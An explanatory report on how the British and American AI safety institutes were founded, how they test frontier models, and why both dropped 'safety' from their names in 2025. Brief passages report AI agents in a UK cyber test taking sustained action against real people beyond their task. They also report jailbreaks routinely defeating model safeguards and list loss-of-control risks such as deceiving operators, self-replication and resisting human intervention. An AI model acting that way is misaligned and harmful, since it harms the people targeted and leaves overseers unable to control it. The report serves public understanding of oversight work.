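# The renaming of the US and UK AI safety institutes in 2025 and what became of them

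## What the two institutes do, and what "safety" and "security" mean for them

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Both began in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. The UK institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

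The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. On 3 June, the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That name changed again in autumn 2026 to fit "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The UK and US governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other in 2025, but as of December 2026 both bodies still test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two new studies of biological AI tools on 26 October 2026. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the US centre asked on 24 November for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person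 could do without it. The new names may have protected the old work, or the old names may never have quite described it. To tell which, one has to know what the two bodies do and which dangers "safety" and "security" each cover.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the developer releases it. The joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 is a convenient example because the testers published their methods along with their scores.

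The US centre's access to new models depended on agreements with their developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the centre. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would get access to major new models before and after their public release. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Britain and the United States had already agreed in April 2024 to test models together.

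OpenAI then gave both institutes a version of o1 for a limited period before launch. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the two teams ran separate tests on cyber skills, biology, and software and AI development. Specialists from the National Security Agency and other federal agencies helped the US team. Some tests were questions with known answers. Another model usually graded o1's responses, and a human then checked the grades. In other tests, o1 worked as an agent. The testers gave it a task and software tools in a virtual environment, and it continued until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Scientific experts also watched o1 work to judge its abilities in more detail.

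The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied made errors when it called tools and formatted its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover. An evaluation measures a model together with the software around it, and NIST cautioned that a version better tuned for tool use might do better on many of the tests. The scores are therefore more likely to understate what o1 can do than to overstate it.

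A raw score is also hard for a minister to interpret, so the testers compared o1 with four other models: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the Americans' 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best of the others 35%, a gap of four challenges. On the British set of 47, most of them private, o1 solved 36% of the tasks at "apprentice" level and the best comparison model 46%. On British software engineering tasks, o1 scored 50% and the best comparison model 67%. In biology, the Americans found o1 about level with the others, though better once they gave it specialist software, and the British published no results. The institutes jointly concluded that o1 performed largely on a par with the comparison models, apart from some extra skill at cryptography challenges, though the samples were too small to support a much stronger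 conclusion.

The institutes gave their findings to OpenAI before it released o1 on 5 December 2024. They published a summary on 18 December. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its own safety report on the model but left out the results, and neither OpenAI nor the institutes gave the model a pass or a fail.

Neither body is a regulator, so neither can demand information, set binding rules or punish companies that break them. The UK institute and the US centre test what developers choose to hand over, and then they advise. The advice can have effects. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how developers and the institute use test findings to strengthen safeguards. But the arrangement remains voluntary. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that when the Trump administration settled the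 details of new hacking tests for the most advanced American models in August 2026, it made those voluntary too.

In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request had put the UK institute's access in doubt, and the institute had no legal power to insist on it.

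### Two words and six risks

In engineering, safety means protection from accidents and security means protection from enemies. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the difference with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message, which noise on the line may garble. She can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to see whether anything has changed. This works for accidental errors but not against Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. Bob receives a corrupted message in both cases, but the remedies differ because Eve intends the harm.

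Lin and colleagues define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) makes a similar distinction, relating safety to the bad consequences of AI failures and security to the protection of particular parts and functions of an AI system.

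Governments use both words more loosely than the researchers do. The researchers use "security" to mean protecting an AI system from attackers, while ministers mostly mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI. A terrorist who gets help with a pathogen from a freely downloadable model is a security threat in the ministers' sense, but has not attacked any AI system. "Safety" has also been used broadly. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, an expert review whose interim edition the UK institute coordinated, counts malicious use as a safety problem, and Lin and colleagues cite this as an example of the confusion.

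For the names of these two bodies, a workable reading is that "safety" covers serious harm from AI whatever its cause, while "security" covers harm to the country or the public that somebody hostile intends. Six risks then sort like this:

| Risk | Does "safety" cover it? | Does "security" cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making a bioweapon | Yes | Yes |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
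| Fraud | Yes | Yes, if ordinary crime counts |
| Biased hiring decisions | Yes | No |
| Chatbot persuasion | Yes | Only if someone hostile directs it |
| Loss of control | Yes | Arguable |

Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as developing bioweapons, carrying out cyberattacks or committing fraud. A switch from "safety" to "security" takes almost nothing away from research on misuse. Fraud fits less clearly under "security" because it threatens people's bank accounts rather than the state, but the UK institute has kept working on it and published a method for measuring how much models help with fraud and cybercrime.

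A focus on security leaves out biased hiring, because a screening program that marks down women's applications does harm without an adversary. It covers only some cases of persuasion. A foreign government that runs chatbots to sway an election is plainly a security problem, but a chatbot that shifts its users' opinions because its training rewarded agreeable answers is not, even if the effect on public opinion is just as large.

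Loss of control is harm that arises because an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. If the test is whether a human intended the harm, this is purely a safety problem, and Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives under safety, including those that threaten human existence. The argument for calling it a security problem rests on what the system does and how people contain it. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. No human had intended this, but it makes little difference to the victims of an intrusion whether a criminal or a stray agent is behind it, and the remedies came from security practice. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports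 that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor runs in real time and took help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Both readings are defensible, so the people in charge have a lot of discretion. Without rewording the mission, a minister could cut research on loss of control as outside a security body's remit, or a director could keep it as central to that remit.

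The new vocabulary also removed less than it seems to, because the testing had leaned towards security from early on. Bias was not one of the three subjects in the o1 evaluation, although OpenAI's own report on o1 did cover it. In November 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its subjects as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among others.

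### Experts without voters, institutes without statutes

A small group of experts, rather than a popular movement, brought about the two institutes. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defines this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help, and standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge. They also share a common policy enterprise, a set of practices they apply to the problem in the belief that people will be better off for it.

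The AI safety researchers of 2023 fit the definition fairly well. They thought governments had a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe. They traced the danger to models whose abilities even the developers could not predict, trusted measurements over company assurances, and promoted testing as the remedy. They were a more mixed group than the epistemic communities scholars usually study. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research has looked narrowly at scientists, one case at a time, but the UK institute's senior staff include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

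Haas argues that such groups gain influence when decision makers are uncertain about a technical problem and turn to specialists for help. The specialists' view of the problem then shapes what the state takes its own interests to be. If members of the group also gain bureaucratic power inside the government, their influence can outlast the uncertainty that produced it.

This route into government bypasses the voters. Pensioners notice within a month if a pensions agency stops paying them, but when an AI testing institute closes, nobody misses a payment or can point to the disaster it would have prevented. Its support comes largely from the officials who wanted its advice, and it can lose that support when they leave. Haas reports a related limit from a study of postwar economic planning, where experts could agree only in areas away from "the political whirl". AI policy soon became political.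 The companies whose models the US centre tests may be the closest thing it has to a constituency. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

A law could make up for some of this. Both governments created their institutes without a statutory basis, which is an act of the legislature that creates a body and sets its duties, so that a minister alone cannot abolish it. SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024) traces the American institute to an executive order by President Biden, which a later president can revoke. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated the centre as industry's main contact in government, as NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* explains. The UK institute is part of a ministry,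 and British ministers can reorganise their departments largely as they see fit.

Britain changed governments in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025. The new governments could rename, redirect or close the institutes, which their opponents had founded, without a vote in Parliament or Congress. A statute would have forced a public debate first, but it would not have fully protected the institutes, since a legislature could still withhold money and the government could still leave the director's post empty.

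### Seven measures of survival

A body can keep its offices and budget and still stop doing what its founders wanted, so it helps to break the question of whether it survived into seven narrower ones. Some of these matter more than others. A mission statement is easy to rewrite, so it is weak evidence by itself. Losing access to models is more serious, because a testing body without that access has lost its purpose, however many staff it has.

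- Mission text, the tasks a body officially has. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute aimed to give governments an understanding of "the safety of frontier AI systems". The AI Security Institute now promises them an understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American task is to be industry's main government contact for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial systems.
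- Staff, above all the number of technical people and whether anyone permanent leads them. The UK institute reports more than 100 technical staff. The US centre had no permanent leader in November 2026.
- Money. The US centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget by the Associated Press's reckoning.
- Legal basis: a statute, an executive order, or only a minister's decision.
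- Access to models, which means whether developers hand them over before release and leave enough time to test them.
- Freedom to publish, including results that embarrass a company or a minister. The US centre still issues guidance, but ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform.
- Reporting line, or who can give the director orders. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the US centre's leaders had recently received a request to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that findings could now change to suit the tech industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

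## How a small group of experts built the institutes, 2023–2024

The British institute began as a scheme for national competitiveness. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* set out a plan for the taskforce to build "sovereign" British capability in these systems, spread their use through the economy and launch pilots in public services within six months. Ministers also promised safety, largely because they thought businesses and the public would not adopt AI they did not trust.

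Within two months, safety had become the taskforce's main job. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street and, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), surprised them by turning the talk from economic opportunities to risks. Each agreed to give his government access to new models before release. On 18 June, the government appointed Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the Financial Times that spring for slowing the race to "God-like" AI. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes safety research as a key focus for the months before a global summit that autumn.

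The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that worked with the taskforce, describes the body's purpose as the same under all three names. That is hard to reconcile with the April announcement. When ministers created the institute, policy officials in DSIT kept the taskforce's other jobs, which were finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability. So one British government had already reframed the body, from competitiveness towards safety, less than two years before another reframed it as a security body.

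### A start-up inside a ministry

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to take the job. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) measured its growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI. The total rose from 3 to 50 in eleven weeks. It had reached 150 by the end of October, according to the taskforce's second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), and was 168 in January 2024, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). Few ministries have hired specialists this fast, though the total measures recruitment rather than testing, and a few veterans can raise it a lot.

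Hogarth could not match the industry's pay, so he recruited people by appealing to the taskforce's mission. The first researchers had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and three safety research groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. By the end of October, the taskforce had also brought in eleven outside organisations. Most worked on dangerous capabilities or on making AI systems secure. ARC Evals tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt, Apollo Research studied deception by models, and Trail of Bits was a cybersecurity firm. The Collective Intelligence Project, which seconded its two founders to the taskforce, was brought in to develop social evaluations.

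The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Taskforce researchers opened the first day with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The UK government had also published a paper on AI risks that included previously classified information.

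The second day mattered more for the future institute. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China, as parties to a statement on testing new models, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release.

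Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute the same day. The taskforce's researchers became its first staff, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. This condition left a later government free to decide that it didn't. The document also promised the institute priority on a new national supercomputer in Bristol.

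### What the companies would hand over

Sunak had told a London technology conference in June 2023 that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. TIME reports that officials had agreed on the phrase before anyone had settled the technical details. The government first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, which would let testers examine a model's inner workings instead of only talking to it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to Britain would have invited the same demand from other governments, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they dropped the request.

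This left the testers working on computers that belonged to the companies under test. If a company's employees could watch, they might adjust a model so that it hid unsafe behaviour and passed. The two sides compromised. The companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would type in no classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could still learn about dangerous subjects by asking for help with an experiment on a harmless virus, because a model that gives expert advice on that virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

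Officials concluded from the argument over weights that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than winning such disputes, because the institute could not do its job without access. Irving told TIME that this kind of relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

The institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. In April it tested the cyber, chemical and biological abilities, safeguards and autonomous behaviour of models that were already public. The main result, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), was that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions, got past the built-in safeguards. The institute also publicly released Inspect, its software for running such tests.

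By November 2024 the institute had evaluated 16 models. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes three methods. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model to assess it quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model through detailed scenarios. In human uplift studies, some participants get the model's help with a potentially harmful task and others don't, and researchers measure whether the help improves performance. At least three of the 16 models were unreleased when they were tested, including Google's Gemini Ultra, according to TIME's sources. Two of the sources said the Gemini Ultra test had found no significant new risks. The institute often withheld its results and what the companies had done about them, citing security and intellectual property, so outsiders could not verify much of its early usefulness.

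### The American institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, and required NIST to write guidelines for testing, including red-teaming. The order did not create an institute by name. Vice President Kamala Harris announced one in London on 1 November, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST to do much of the testing work. The institute got its mandate from the order, but because the department had created it, it could continue after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

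In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly director of the US institute. Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, had helped write his executive order on AI. Elham Tabassi, a long-serving NIST scientist who had led the agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, became the first chief technology officer. Neither came from an AI company or a safety nonprofit, but Paul Christiano, who joined in April as head of AI safety, had worked at both.

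The day after Kelly's appointment, the department launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to help NIST develop its guidelines. This gave a small agency access to a lot of outside knowledge, although the members included developers whose models it meant to test. The centre had little money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in March 2024, and its staff worked in what TIME called "moldy offices in Maryland and Colorado".

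The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the department announced on 29 August 2024, gave the centre its first formal access to unreleased models, though either company could withdraw. They also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The centre planned to work with the British institute to suggest ways the companies could make their models safer. The first published results, in November, were for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers found it better than any other model they had tried on software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that jailbreaks could "routinely" defeat its safeguards.

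### The people and their connections

The same few organisations keep turning up in the careers of the people who built the two bodies.

| Person | Background | Part in the institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | Chair of the taskforce, then of the UK institute |
| Matt Clifford | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which backs new technology companies | Helped design the taskforce; vice-chair of its advisory board |
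| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Joined the taskforce in October 2023; the UK institute's chief technology officer |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Research director, later chief scientist, of the UK institute |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Helped plan the taskforce's research; left by February 2024 |
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | UK advisory board; chair of the international report on AI safety |
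| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center | UK advisory board; head of AI safety at the US centre |
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House | First director of the US centre |

Christiano's career links more of these organisations than anyone else's. He ran OpenAI's work on aligning language models, or training them to do what people intend. In 2021 he left and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team became ARC Evals. The British taskforce put him on its advisory board and made ARC Evals a partner. Seven months later he was working for the American government. Together, these jobs covered developing frontier models, inventing tests for them and using those tests in government.

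Much of the money for safety research came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz largely finances. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many members of the movement consider catastrophic risk from AI among the most important problems. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. According to Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), Christiano was then working at OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with the foundation's executive director.

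People also moved from government to the companies. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) concerns Sunak's request to take a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies that had promised him access in 2023. Clifford also joined Anthropic, as managing director of international affairs. The openDemocracy article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* attacks his move as a gain for American technology companies at Britain's expense. Kelly also joined Anthropic after leaving the US centre. These moves don't prove that anyone shaped policy for a future employer, but they show how few people had both the technical contacts and the government experience that each side wanted.

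### The critics and the replies

Politico published the best-known investigations of this network in 2023. In September, Laurie Clarke wrote about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI plans, particularly people and groups with ties to effective altruism. An October story covered the US. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises its finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the chamber's work on AI legislation each had one. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which finds one- or two-year posts for people with technical expertise. Horizon had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit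 placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

In December, Politico reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped to draft Biden's executive order. RAND acknowledged their part in it. The British taskforce had named one of those staff, Jeff Alstott, as a collaborator in September. RAND's role in the order is better evidence of influence on the US centre's origins than the fellowships are, because Lazzaro's list of the fellows' workplaces does not include the Commerce Department, where the centre began. The list does include both congressional committees that took up bills on the centre in 2024.

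The critics complained mainly about priorities. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that worries about human extinction often drew attention away from the harms companies were already causing and from enforcing existing law. Byline Times also suggested a commercial motive, since fear of future systems might help today's leading firms shut out competitors. It reported that the Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company. Its article documents many connections and some large grants, but does not identify a taskforce decision that any of these connections changed.

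There was resistance inside NIST as well. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* cites a March 2024 VentureBeat report, based on anonymous sources, of a "mutiny" among the agency's staff over Christiano's expected appointment. Raimondo appointed him in April.

Most replies to the accusations concerned conduct or the seriousness of the risk. When the government appointed Hogarth, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The taskforce applied the ministry's ordinary conflict-of-interest rules to everyone else, but DSIT did not answer when Byline Times asked what that meant in practice. Responding to later, similar accusations in Fortune (2025), an Open Philanthropy spokesperson said the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised,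 and that much of its other funding went to scientific and technological progress. Leung's defence, which she gave to TIME, was that decisions about dangerous models belonged with a public body because nobody outside government had the legitimacy to make them.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk had merged into a single epistemic community, and that recruitment and research sustained each other. Newcomers learned which problems mattered from the same network that offered them grants and jobs. These ties don't settle whether the community's beliefs are right, since climate scientists also train one another, sit on the same panels and advise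 governments.

The British institute's demand for model weights is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that AI companies captured it. If the companies had designed the institute for their own ends, its officials would hardly have begun by demanding the companies' most valuable property. But the outcome gives critics a better argument. The government backed down because it depended on voluntary access, and it would have had the same reason to back down whoever had paid for the researchers' earlier work.

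### What each body was originally for

In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute the task of making sudden progress in AI less of a surprise to Britain and the rest of the world. The paper defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and counts psychological, social and economic harms as well as physical ones. It defines AI security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack. The department put both within the institute's scope and gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, promoting basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

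No single document did the same for the American centre, but three together can be compared with the British paper: the executive order, the White House's description of the centre's tasks when Harris announced it in November 2023, and the strategy the centre published in May 2024. The strategy focused on advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice and cooperating with other institutions.

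| Subject | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | One of four testing priorities | Tests and guidance on dangerous capabilities |
| Loss of control | A testing priority, including deception of operators, self-replication and resistance to human intervention | Among the dangers that the executive order lists for the largest models |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of a testing priority on societal impacts | Guidance on identifying and reducing "harmful algorithmic discrimination" |
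| Other effects on society | Psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, and trust in democracy | Guidance on privacy and on labelling AI-generated content |
| Safeguards and system security | A testing priority | Guidelines for red-teaming |
| Standards | Advice and tools for regulators | A central task |

Biden's order treated loss of control as a security risk. It described certain large models as posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, for example by making weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The British paper also made loss of control a priority in its own right. In Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed on a text that singled out two kinds of capability as needing safeguards: helping with chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight.

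Bias was less prominent in the British programme. The November 2023 paper lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for evaluation, and software for finding bias in training data as a possible research project. In October 2023 the taskforce had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, to work on social harms. By February 2024 she had stepped back, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was leading the work on societal impacts. In his report that month, Hogarth described that work as studying how interaction with AI affects people and what they use it for, and did not mention bias. In October 2024 the institute gave the manipulation of people's beliefs and the quality of AI advice as its examples. Bias had therefore become less prominent in the institute's stated priorities before the 2025 renaming, and the shift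 began while the Conservatives were still in office. Comparing the founding paper only with documents from after the renaming would wrongly attribute all of that change to the new name.

### Security work before the renamings

Three of the seven original members of the taskforce's advisory board, all in place by September 2023, were national security officials: the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The founding paper's main reason for having a government body was also partly about security, since only a state can run tests that require secret knowledge of weapons. The institute chose chemical and biological capabilities and offensive cyber capabilities as its first subjects for misuse testing.

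The American centre moved the same way during 2024. On 24 October Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that made it the government's primary contact for companies willing to have frontier models tested, and told it to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce followed on 20 November. According to NIST, its first members were:

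- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The members agreed to work together on developing tests, assessing risks and running red-teaming exercises. Their stated aims included maintaining American leadership in AI and stopping adversaries from misusing American technology. Raimondo called safe and secure AI innovation an economic priority and a national security imperative.

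The taskforce was a way of carrying out the memorandum, which Biden had signed before the presidential election. That counts against reading the announcement, made two weeks after Trump won, as mainly an attempt to make the centre useful to the incoming administration. The timing may still have influenced the wording. The choice of subjects is harder to attribute to the election, because the executive order had listed weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control a year earlier.

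### Two promises of a statute

From the taskforce onwards, DSIT's most senior civil servant was accountable for the UK institute's spending, and DSIT ministers answered for the institute in Parliament. Hogarth reported to both the technology secretary and the prime minister, which gave him unusual access to Downing Street, but that access depended on who was prime minister. Sunak lost the general election of July 2024. The new Labour government had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan in November as a critical step towards "the power and independence" that the institute needed. No such bill had reached Parliament by January 2025.

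In April 2024 Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Republican Todd Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with two other senators. The bill would have written the AI Safety Institute into law, with voluntary standards and tests. The committee approved it in July. Young was one of the senators with a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, though Lazzaro's account doesn't connect the fellow to the bill.

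The House Science Committee approved its own bill in September, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It proposed a similar permanent body at NIST but called it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Some of the centre's supporters in Congress were thus ready to drop the word "safety" nine months before the Commerce Department did.

In October, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass a law before the end of the year. Neither bill reached a floor vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, seventeen days before Trump took office.

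## Britain renames its institute, February 2025

Labour's AI bill would have replaced voluntary access to models with a legal duty. The party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation", as quoted by Computer Weekly, and ministers first planned to deliver it through a short bill within months of the election. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that the bill would have required companies to hand over their models to the UK institute for testing. In *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024), a statement to MPs, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the same law would give the institute a permanent remit and that he would consult on it shortly.

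Kyle used that statement to appoint Matt Clifford, who had helped design the original taskforce, to write a plan for economic growth through AI. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January, mostly concerns computing power, data centres, the use of AI in public services and the creation of British "national champions". Clifford treated the institute as a national asset. He recommended that ministers expand its research on model testing, basic safety and society's resilience to AI, and he described its success as a growing source of international influence. He also wanted any new regulation to preserve the trust and collaboration the institute had built up.

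The UK government agreed to the recommendation the same day. It left the institute's funding to the coming spending reviews, repeated that it intended to make the institute a statutory body, and gave spring 2025 as the delivery date. So one month before the renaming, ministers had agreed in writing to enlarge the AI Safety Institute, including its work on society.

Labour sources told The Guardian early in 2025 that ministers, trying to please the Trump administration, would not publish the bill before the summer, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Lord Holmes, who had proposed a private member's bill on AI, complained that the government was now "siding instead with the US and Big Tech", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). By June, Kyle had postponed the bill to the next parliamentary session,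 which was expected to open in about May 2026, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*.

### The Paris summit

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. It had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley had been limited to 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Macron wanted to talk about investment and the uses of AI, and announced more than €109 billion in commitments to France.

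JD Vance, the American vice president, went further in *Remarks* (Vance, 2025), telling the summit that his subject was AI opportunity and that safety had been the title of an earlier conference. His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of "ideological bias", and that the administration would use AI to create jobs. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

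Two other passages are more relevant to Britain. Vance warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and Washington might have seen a law forcing those companies to hand over models as an example of this. He also argued that it was legitimate to stop a predator from preying on a child online, but not to stop an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation.

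About 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The Law Gazette noted that the Americans declined to give official reasons. CSIS relays reports that they disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

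According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign because it did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address the harder questions AI raises for national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, which makes it harder to attribute the refusal to a dislike of environmental language. Downing Street also denied that it was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US," according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). When Lord Effingham asked about the refusal that summer, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons as the spokesperson in almost the same words.

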